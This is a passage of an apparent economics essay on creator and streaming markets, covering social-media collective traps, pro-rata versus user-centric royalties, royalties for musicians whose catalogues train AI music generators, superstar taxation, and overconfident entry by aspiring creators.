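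Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured both values in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others kept using it. They then asked how that amount would change if the other participants at the same university were also asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all participants at their university, including themselves, deactivate.

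The answers could have real consequences. For the individual question, the researchers would later draw a price at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied that they would accept it. A student who asked for too much could miss a worthwhile offer, so the best strategy was to answer honestly. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, report these averages for four weeks:

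| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment a user needs when others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount a user would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Amount students would pay for everyone to quit, including nonusers | $43 | $9 |

By the usual method, 1,000 average TikTok users gain $55,000 over the four weeks, but they lose $24,000 compared with a campus where nobody has the app. Most nonusers would also pay for a shutdown, including 83% of TikTok nonusers.

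Among users who wished for a shutdown, the most common reason they gave for staying was fear of missing out. It was the main reason for 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. The researchers included a maps app for comparison, and only 5% of students said they would prefer a world without it.

The trap's existence is more certain than its size. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the app's presence on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Among Instagram users, 46% put a negative value on the app's presence and 57% preferred a world without it. Bursztyn and colleagues still found a strong correlation between individual students' answers to the two kinds of question.

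College students also aren't typical users. A four-week campus shutdown differs from a world without TikTok because friends at other universities would still be using it, and people would have little time to develop other ways of keeping in touch. The experiment doesn't separate creators' videos from messages and news about friends. The trap may be weaker on music and film services, where staying away carries less social risk.

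### Two ways to divide a streaming pool

Spotify divides royalties by share of streams, a method called pro-rata. Under the main alternative, user-centric payment, each subscriber's money goes only to the artists that person played.

Suppose Ana and Ben each pay $10 a month, and $7 of each payment goes to artists. Ana plays a pop star 90 times, and Ben plays a folk singer 10 times.

| | Pop star | Folk singer |
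|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata | $12.60 | $1.40 |
| User-centric | $7 | $7 |

Under pro-rata, $5.60 of Ben's money goes to a star he never plays. But user-centric payment doesn't always favour less popular artists. If Ana were the folk fan and Ben the pop fan, switching to user-centric payment would move the same $5.60 from the folk singer to the star. *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (2023) describes the general result that pro-rata pays more to artists whose listeners stream a lot.

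The two methods also reward different behaviour. Under user-centric payment, the star earns nothing extra from Ana's 91st play, because all her money already goes to the star. An artist would have more reason to win over listeners who play little other music, and less reason to encourage repeat plays.

Researchers disagree about whether pro-rata or user-centric payment is better. *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* and other early studies compared the two methods by general principles of fairness and found powerful arguments for user-centric payment. *Monotonicity in streaming problems* (2026) tests how the methods respond when an artist's or a user's streams increase, and its results favour pro-rata.

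Pro-rata payment can also reward fraud. Suppose a fraudster joins Ana and Ben's service for $10 and uses a bot to play one song 900 times. Pro-rata would pay the fraudster $18.90, while user-centric payment would return at most $7. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (2026) defends pro-rata with a model in which honesty is every artist's best choice as long as the technology for faking streams isn't too powerful. The limit depends on the artists' genuine shares of streams.

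### How much money would move?

France's National Music Centre (CNM) used data from Spotify and Deezer to simulate a switch to user-centric payment. Royalties for the ten most popular artists would fall by 17.2%, from 9.3% of payouts to 7.7%, according to Music In Africa's *Study reveals ‘limited impact’ with user-centric streaming payouts*. CNM's *Music streaming* (2021) reports an average difference of only a few euros for artists outside the 10,000 most played.

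Meyn, Kandziora and Albers used data from 3,326 people to estimate that the change would redistribute nearly €170 million a year at Spotify. That is less than 2% of what Spotify paid out in 2025, though it could matter to some musicians.

Moreau, Wikström and colleagues (2024), in *Alternative payment models in the music streaming market*, found that user-centric payment would take money mainly from rap and hip-hop, superstars and new releases. Their working paper, *Implementing a user-centric payment model in the music streaming market*, reports a data set of 890 million streams by 154,505 users. They also tested "artist-centric" payment, which aims to pay professional musicians more, and found that it didn't significantly increase their pay.

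The royalty changes that platforms have already made redistribute little money. Jensen (2024), in *Rethinking Music Streaming Royalties*, reports that Deezer expected its reform to redistribute 1% to 2% of revenue. Deezer gives double weight to streams that don't come from algorithmic recommendations, and to artists with more than 1,000 streams a month. Spotify's 1,000-stream minimum affects about 0.5% of streams. Jensen and Wikström (2025), in *Expectation Meets Reality*, compared five alternative methods using data from 160,000 users in France. They found that methods built on a clear principle generally achieved their own aims better than methods designed to help a particular group of artists.

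With the pool fixed, all these payments are transfers, so a new formula would change total welfare only indirectly, for example by changing which musicians stay in the market or how much people spend on fraud.

### Paying the musicians behind generated music

Neither payout method covers a musician whose recordings helped train an AI model, because listeners stream the generated song instead. In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues proposed a contract for such musicians that combines a fixed fee with a royalty based on an estimate of how much each musician's catalogue contributed to the model's output.

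The more accurate the estimate, the larger the royalty. Zhang and colleagues measure accuracy by I, which is normally between 0 (the estimate reveals nothing) and 1 (perfect). Their benchmark royalty rate is

royalty rate = I/α,

up to a maximum of 100%, where α measures how much the musician dislikes uncertain income. If α is 2, the rate is 50% for a perfect estimate and 5% when I is 0.1. With a poor estimate, a royalty mostly exposes the musician to luck, so the benchmark relies on a fixed fee.

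To test current methods, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a music generator on 22 artists' catalogues, then retrained it 22 times, leaving out one catalogue each time. The difference showed how much the missing artist had contributed. They compared this with two estimates that need less computation and found that at most one artist's contribution was clear enough for a royalty to work better than a fixed fee. The two estimates ranked artists' contributions about equally well, but their scales differed by a factor of roughly a thousand, so they could imply very different payments. In a second test, which used 100 artists and a model that writes notes instead of audio, no artist's contribution was clear enough to favour a royalty.

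A platform interested only in profit would offer no royalty even if the estimates were perfect. Because musicians dislike risk, the platform would have to raise the fixed fee to compensate them for an uncertain royalty. The benchmark applies only if someone, such as a regulator, also wants payments to reflect contributions.

The fixed fee has a drawback for musicians too. In the model, it only has to match what they could earn without licensing their work. If competition from music generated by the platform's AI cuts a musician's independent income from $10,000 to $6,000, the platform can lower its offer from $10,000 to $6,000. Musicians who negotiated together might get more, but the model assumes that each one negotiates separately.

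### Taxing superstar income

Taxes can pass some of a star's gains on to people outside the market, but they may also discourage stars from working. In a standard calculation, the top tax rate that raises the most revenue is

1/(1 + ρε).

Here ρ is one less than the power-law exponent of top incomes. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which taxable income rises when people keep 1% more of each extra dollar. In *Taxation and the Superrich*, Scheuer and Slemrod (2019) use American values of about 1.4 for ρ and 0.3 for ε, which give a rate of 70%. A higher rate would leave both top earners and the government with less money.

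*The Taxation of Superstars* (Scheuer and Werning, 2016) shows how superstar effects change the calculation. When a performer works harder or improves, their income can rise more than proportionally, as in the example based on Rosen's theory. Studies of ordinary workers, or of tax changes too brief for people to change jobs, miss this effect and underestimate ε for stars.

Scheuer and Werning base their correction on the pay of chief executives. It raises ε from 0.3 to

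0.3/(1 − 1.4 × 0.3) = 0.52.

The revenue-maximising rate then falls from 70% to about 58% (Scheuer and Slemrod give 57%). How strongly entertainers respond to taxes could be different.

The lower rate comes from comparing two explanations of the same observed incomes. If a new technology creates superstars, it also makes incomes more unequal, which lowers ρ. In Scheuer and Werning's benchmark cases, the fall in ρ exactly offsets the rise in ε, so the best tax rate stays the same. If recommenders increased the superstar effect, that alone would not justify raising or lowering taxes.

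People can also respond to a tax without working less. A creator who owns a snack company might take less salary and sell shares later, because the profit would be taxed as a capital gain, at a lower rate. Capital gains made up 60% of reported income for the 400 highest-income Americans in 2014. Taxing salaries and capital gains similarly would reduce ε and allow a higher top rate.

### Taxing income taken from rivals

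Scheuer and Werning leave out income that comes at other people's expense. Such income can reverse the effect of a tax on welfare. Suppose a star could record another album that would bring in $1 million but take effort the star values at $400,000. The star would make the album at a tax rate of 50%, which leaves $500,000, but not at 70%, which leaves $300,000.

A higher tax might prevent the release of an album that would have cost $400,000 to make and earned $1 million in sales. If the buyers had nothing else they wanted to hear, and would have paid exactly what the music is worth to them, the tax destroys $600,000 of value. If 90% of the sales would have been taken from equally good albums, the new album would have added only $100,000 of value, so the tax prevents a loss of $300,000.

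A tax can also reduce overcrowding, but only if it falls more heavily on the prize than on other income. In the singing contest with a $1 million prize, 20 people entered when each gave up a $50,000 wage. A 50% tax on all income would halve both the prize and the wage, so the same number would enter. If the tax applied only to very large incomes, ten people would enter, together giving up $500,000 in wages instead of $1 million. Viewers would lose only about $43,000 worth of quality. If automation left contestants with no taxable wage to give up, even a flat tax could discourage entry, though this is conjecture.

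Tax authorities usually can't tell how much of a person's income came from rivals. Rothschild and Scheuer (2015), in *Optimal Taxation with Rent-Seeking*, study what rate to set when they can see only total income. Rent-seeking means trying to capture existing value instead of creating more. In the simplest version of the model, where everyone is alike, the best tax rate is

s × t/(1 + (1 − s)σΔ).

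s is the share of income that comes from rent-seeking, and t is the tax that would correct rent-seeking if the authorities could tax it separately. σ is how easily people switch between rent-seeking and productive work. Δ is positive if more rent-seeking mainly reduces what other rent-seekers earn, and negative if it mainly reduces what productive workers earn.

Suppose 10% of income comes from competing for a fixed prize, so t is 100%. A simple correction would be a 10% tax, but if σ and Δ are both 1, the best rate is only about 5%. The best rate is lower because when the tax makes some people compete less, the prize becomes easier to win, and others leave productive work to compete for it. Creators who buy promotion to take viewers from one another are in a similar position.

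The best rate is higher than the simple correction when productive people bear the loss, as original musicians might if copycats took their listeners. Suppose again that 10% of income comes from rent-seeking, and that each 1% increase in rent-seeking effort cuts the reward for productive work by 0.3% but leaves other rent-seekers' rewards unchanged. The simple correction is then 27%. With σ still at 1, the formula gives 37%, because reducing rent-seeking also makes productive work more attractive.

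Rothschild and Scheuer advise caution about using income tax to discourage rent-seeking. Even if a government knew how much of creators' income came at other people's expense, it would still need to know whether those people were doing useful work.

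## What happens to those who try and fail

Most people who compete for an audience earn little and eventually stop, but trying isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who knew the odds and enjoyed performing may have made a reasonable choice, even if they lost a year. Trying is a mistake when a person would have stayed out if they had judged their own chances correctly.

### Betting on one's own skill

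In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested how people judge those chances. Members of a group decided at the same time whether to enter a market with a known capacity. If the capacity was four, the four highest-ranked entrants shared $50, from $20 for the first to $5 for the fourth. Every other entrant lost $10, and staying out cost nothing. With nine entrants, the five losers' losses equalled the winners' gains, so with more than nine, the entrants lost money as a group.

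Entrants were ranked by a random draw in some rounds and by a quiz or puzzles, completed after deciding whether to enter, in others. More people entered when skill counted. The effect was strongest among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would affect their pay, and in those sessions the entrants lost money on average. Many expected the average entrant to lose but entered anyway. Camerer and Lovallo call this reference group neglect, because these people overlooked that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason. New creators may make the same mistake if they compare themselves with their friends instead of their rivals, who also thought they were good enough to perform.

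Business founders show a similar gap. In a 1988 survey of 2,994 entrepreneurs by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, but only 39% put the chance that high for businesses like theirs.

Grieco and Hogarth argue that excess entry can occur without overconfidence, because people like uncertain bets when the outcome depends on their own competence. Their experiment supported this explanation. If they are right, better information about the odds may not keep many people out.

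How hard a task looks also affects how many people compete. In market-entry experiments, people crowd into contests on easy tasks and avoid contests on hard ones, where they tend to assume others will do better. Filming a video on a phone looks easy, so too many people could try it even though finding an audience is hard. Those experiments didn't involve creators, so this application is conjecture.

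### Wishes and career choices

Many young people like the idea of being a creator. Fortune (2026) cites a 2023 Morning Consult survey in which about 57% of Generation Z (born roughly between 1997 and 2012) wanted to become influencers, as did 41% of all adults. The market research company YPulse reports in *Gen Z’s Influencer Ambitions, Debunked* (2026) that 60% of people aged 13 to 24 would like to be an online celebrity.

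The answers change when the question asks people to choose between fame and privacy. YPulse's *More Gen Z would prefer to have a private life over fame* (2026) describes a Yahoo/YouGov poll of people aged 18 to 30, in which 79% would choose a private life and 9% would choose fame. Someone could, without contradiction, want to be an online celebrity but turn it down if it meant giving up their privacy.

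Questions about what people are doing come closer to measuring entry. In the 2025 YPulse survey, 33% said they were actively trying to become online celebrities. Prospect reported a poll of more than 1,200 Britons aged 16 to 25 in which 13% already considered themselves content creators and another 37% wanted to become one. Even "trying" can mean posting after school, which requires giving up much less than leaving a job does.

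The best evidence on career plans comes from PISA, an international test and survey that asks representative samples of 15-year-olds what job they expect to have. The OECD's *The State of Global Teenage Career Preparation* (2025) reports that 39% were unclear about their career expectations. Of those who named a job in 2022, 58% expected to work in a profession such as medicine, engineering or teaching. In countries that have taken part since 2000, that share rose from 48% to 59%, so the growth of social media did not cause a general move away from conventional careers. The OECD category also includes social and cultural professions, so it may contain some aspiring performers.

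Disappointment is common in ordinary careers too. In England, three times as many students expect a professional job as there are such jobs. But a student who trains as an engineer and doesn't get the job they wanted may still have a qualification that other employers value.

There is much less evidence on what aspiring creators expect to earn. About 53% of Generation Z respondents in the Morning Consult survey would leave their current work if content creation paid enough to support their lifestyle, but this doesn't mean they expect it to. YPulse identifies pay as the biggest attraction. Aspiring influencers surveyed by Adobe, which sells video-editing software, ranked flexible hours first among their motives, better pay fourth and fame eleventh. Nearly half of online creators earn less than $15,000 a year, according to UW-Stout's *From Norway to Wisconsin, children want to be social media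 influencers*. To show that aspirants are overconfident, researchers would have to compare each person's predicted income with what that person later earned.

### When better entertainment discourages education

People who chase an audience and fail can leave others worse off if they gave up an education that would have benefited other people. Cong and Li (2023) model this possibility in *Amusing Ourselves to Death*. The results here come from the March 2024 revision.

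People first decide whether to seek an education, which costs some of them more than others. Those who succeed become either experts or educated workers. Experts, such as the head of a research laboratory, sell guidance that only educated people can use. Anyone can then pay to become an influencer, who in this model provides pure entertainment. Everyone else follows an influencer, and experts and educated workers can also stop working together and follow one.

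When more people choose education, a smaller share of them become experts, because expert positions are scarce. Each expert then has more workers to advise, so experts and workers both depend on enough other people choosing education.

People keep becoming influencers until it is worth no more than watching one. Anyone without an education therefore expects to gain

(1 − β)u,

where u is the value that entertainment creates for each follower and β is the share that goes to the influencer.

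The table uses one of Cong and Li's numerical examples, in which followers keep a third of the entertainment value, three-quarters of those who seek an education succeed, and educated people earn no regular salary beyond what they gain from working together.

| Entertainment value, u | Share who seek an education | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.93 |
| 1.9 | 82% or 0% | 0.97 or 0.63 |
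| 3 | 0% | 1.00 |

When u is 1.9, the result depends on what people expect. If they expect 82% to study, each expert would average about six workers to advise, and education is worthwhile. If they expect nobody to study, an expert would average less than half a worker and would do better watching videos. Education has no use without experts, so nobody studies, as expected, and total welfare is 35% lower than it could have been.

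In the last row, nobody studies, but total welfare is higher than in the first row because the entertainment is so good. This complicates the paper's warning, because low education is not a loss in itself in this model. The result depends on counting all entertainment as a benefit, and Cong and Li note that viewers with poor self-control may gain less.

Education disappears completely in the model also because educated people earn no regular salary. If they earned one of 0.4 in the model's units, 30% would still seek an education after the market for expert advice collapsed. Lowering that salary has much the same effect on education as improving entertainment. Automation could therefore discourage study by reducing educated people's pay, but this is conjecture, and the model leaves out machines that could replace the experts.

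### Why a tax on influencers may not help

Suppose u is 2 and becoming an influencer costs 2. Each influencer then has 2 followers. If a tax raises the cost to 3, influencers leave until each remaining one has 2.75 followers, and the extra income exactly covers the tax. People without an education still gain 0.67, so the tax gives nobody a new reason to study.

The tax can still raise total welfare by reducing what people spend on becoming influencers, but viewers who value variety are worse off when influencers leave. A tax on watching instead makes being a follower less attractive relative to education. Cong and Li find that subsidising education can also help when the problem is mild, but a large subsidy may cost more than it achieves.

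These results follow from experts and workers needing each other, and don't require education to benefit society at large. In an extension, Cong and Li assume that each person doing educated work also benefits from the total number of others doing it. With this benefit, everyone can continue to study until u reaches 3.65 if people are optimistic, compared with 1.4 without it. But if pessimism causes a collapse when u is about 1.8, the welfare loss rises from 38% to 62%. Cong and Li's broader concern, that too little education leads to bad collective decisions on matters such as the environment, depends on a social benefit of this kind.

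Causal evidence supports one part of the mechanism, the idea that entertainment crowds out study. *Digital Distractions with Peer Influence* (Barwick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines students at a Chinese university that assigned roommates at random. An increase of one standard deviation in a student's app use lowered grades by about 36% of a standard deviation and later wages by 2.3%. Roommates' app use also did harm, with an effect more than half as large. However, the study measured time on apps, not attempts to become a creator.

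### Losing an audience

A creator can also fail after years of success if a platform changes its ranking. The American publisher LittleThings closed in February 2018, and its chief executive said a change to Facebook's ranking had removed about 75% of its unpaid traffic. The company had staff and other costs to cover, so its closure doesn't show how individual creators fare after such a change.

Payment thresholds can turn a small fall in views into a total loss of one kind of income. Suppose a channel's short videos get 11 million qualifying views over 90 days, and a ranking change reduces that by 20%, to 8.8 million. That is below YouTube's new threshold of 10 million, so the channel loses its whole share of revenue from short videos. Its other income may continue, but its owner can't easily plan for this loss because views depend on a ranking the owner doesn't control.

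Research on the personal effects is mostly descriptive. A researcher writing in ThePrint observed precarious income, unequal pay and mental health problems among travel influencers and other creators. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 British and American creators for the marketing agency Billion Dollar Boy, 52% reported burnout and 37% had considered leaving the industry. The survey covered current creators, so it missed people who had already quit, and without a comparison group it can't show whether creators suffer more than other self-employed people.

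In *Impacts of Algorithm-Powered Short Videos on Employment and Mental Health*, Liao and Huang (2025) come closer to identifying a cause by comparing people in China before and after they were exposed to short videos. They estimate that the videos increased employment by 7.5%, mainly through part-time jobs. The gains were larger for people with less education or lower incomes, people from rural areas, and mothers of young children. Mental health got worse. Short-video platforms may therefore create work for people with few alternatives while harming their mental health. The estimate depends on separating the effect of the videos from other changes in the same people's lives.

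### Do early leaders stay ahead?

Leaders often keep their places in the short term. Each week, 13% of Twitch's top 1,000 streamers left that group, but streamers near the cutoff can drop out one week and return the next, so the weekly figure is a poor measure of how long a successful career lasts. If departures were random and permanent, fewer than one of the original 1,000 would remain after a year.

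Spotify's finding that eight in ten artists stayed above $100,000 covers several years, but it includes only artists who had already reached that level. A newcomer can't use it to judge how likely they are to get there or how long to keep trying. To find that out, researchers would need to follow everyone who started in the same year, including those who quit.

### Rank and well-being

Rank is a positional good, so entry can't raise everyone's position. If 900 newcomers join 100 established creators and all finish below them, the creator who used to be last moves into the top tenth without gaining any audience. The newcomers fill the bottom nine-tenths.

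The effects on well-being may not cancel out in the same way. In *Inequality at Work* (2012), David Card and colleagues told a random group of University of California employees about a website that listed their co-workers' pay. Those who earned less than was typical for similar jobs in their department became less satisfied and more interested in finding other work, while those who earned more were no happier. In that setting, revealing how people's pay compared reduced average satisfaction even though nobody's pay changed.

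Public follower counts might have a similar effect on creators, but this is conjecture. Employees may see a lower salary as unfair treatment by their employer, whereas creators may blame a small audience on luck, their own work or the recommender. Hobbyists may not care about rank.

### Many small rankings

People who place low in one ranking can respond by caring about another. Willemyns argues in *At least you're likable* that people compete for status mainly within their own fields, so a chef doesn't worry about having less status than a senator. The internet let marble-racing fans and flag enthusiasts around the world find others who share their interest. AI tools could allow more such communities by making it affordable to produce things for very small audiences.

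Suppose people each join five groups of ten, and their ranks in the groups are independent. About 41% of them will come first in at least one group. Joining more groups doesn't change the average rank in any group, but people can gain if they care most about the groups where they do well.

In *The Local-Ladder Effect* (2012), Cameron Anderson and colleagues found that respect and admiration within people's face-to-face groups predicted their well-being better than income and education did. The people in those groups knew one another, so the result may not apply to an online ranking of strangers.

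Attention is also concentrated at the top in small communities. Willemyns points out that the tenth-best reviewer of fountain pens may have hardly any audience. Drawing on the philosopher René Girard, he also argues that people compete most intensely with those close to them, so competition could feel even worse in a small community. Wealth and fame also carry over from one field to another, so a celebrity who takes up fountain pens may quickly overtake people who have reviewed them for years.

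Status in a small community may also bring in very little money. A creator who needs $30,000 a year and keeps $4.50 of each $5 monthly subscription needs about 556 subscribers. If 2% of the audience subscribes, that requires an audience of nearly 28,000, so the best member of a community of 500 can gain recognition there but probably can't earn a living.

### Do recommenders create communities?

A recommender can spread audiences beyond a common list of hits, as the Netflix and Spotify studies found. Cong and Li give the example of an algorithm that shows a minor sports league to people from the league's region, who might otherwise watch only the most famous league.

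But a recommender can give artists an audience without giving them a community. Suppose it finds 5,000 listeners for a folk singer, but none of them know about the others. The singer earns royalties but doesn't gain a place in a group whose members know and respect one another. Group chats, forums and local concerts may do more to give singers a place in such a group.

Recommenders can also leave creators comparing themselves with global stars, even while showing audiences niche work. In YPulse's *Celebrities and Influencers Report* (2026), 62% of respondents said they were tired of seeing the same big names, and the company reports that trust is moving towards smaller creators. These findings are based on opinions, not on what people's feeds contained. The Netflix and Spotify studies measured what audiences chose, so they can't show whose success creators compare with their own.

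### Telling entrants the odds

A platform could publish what happened to everyone who began posting seriously in a given year. The figures would be most useful if they included people who quit and showed hours worked and earnings after production costs.

Accurate figures may still have a limited effect. In Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, many people entered even though they expected the average entrant to lose money. Evidence about a person's own ability may be more persuasive. Many new esports professionals left once they learned how good they were. A recommender could give new creators similar evidence through a trial, showing their work to a fixed number of suitable viewers and reporting how it compares with other newcomers' work.

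Who gives the advice may matter too. According to UW-Stout's account of research on children's career plans, students learned more from conversations with teachers, relatives and professionals than from online questionnaires. A working creator who explains their costs and failed projects might therefore influence a student more than a table of earnings.

### Does income support encourage more people to enter?

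How many people enter depends partly on who receives the money. In the singing contest with a $1 million prize, paying everyone $10,000 would not change the difference between working and competing, so 20 people would still enter. If only people without a job received it, competing would cost each person about $40,000 instead of $50,000, and about 25 would enter.

In the contest example, people care only about average income. In practice, a guaranteed income makes losing less frightening and helps people who couldn't otherwise afford to try. It could also let people stop competing if they saw performing as their only escape from poverty. Income support can therefore bring in some people while reducing the number who compete out of desperation, and either effect could be larger.

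From 2022, the Irish government paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists chosen by lottery from a larger group of applicants. The recipients spent more time on their art and reported less anxiety than the applicants who missed out. The lottery makes this stronger evidence than a survey of volunteers. But everyone in the comparison had already chosen the arts, so the results can't show how many new people a permanent payment would attract.

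Support can be worth providing even if it leads more people to compete. Some newcomers may be talented people who previously couldn't afford to try, and the number of entrants doesn't measure the harm to contestants who go hungry. Support open to everyone, including people who stop performing, at least doesn't pay anyone to continue.

### Audiences that move and careers with a fallback

A creator who has followers' email addresses can still reach them after a ranking change or a move to another platform. Platforms could offer similar protection by letting followers agree to transfer their subscriptions to other platforms. This would make creators' income steadier and give them more bargaining power with platforms. It would help newcomers less, because they have few followers to move and might face established stars on every new platform from its first day.

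A fallback helps people who never find an audience. They can keep a part-time job while they try, or learn skills that employers will pay for, such as editing, teaching or running a business. Arizona State University is offering a degree in content creation, according to Fortune. Its value to unsuccessful creators will depend on whether they can use it in other work, and automation could remove some of those jobs too.

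Like income support, a fallback can attract more contestants by making failure less harmful, so their combined losses may not fall. The benefit is clearest for people who would have tried anyway, because they can stop without starting again from nothing.
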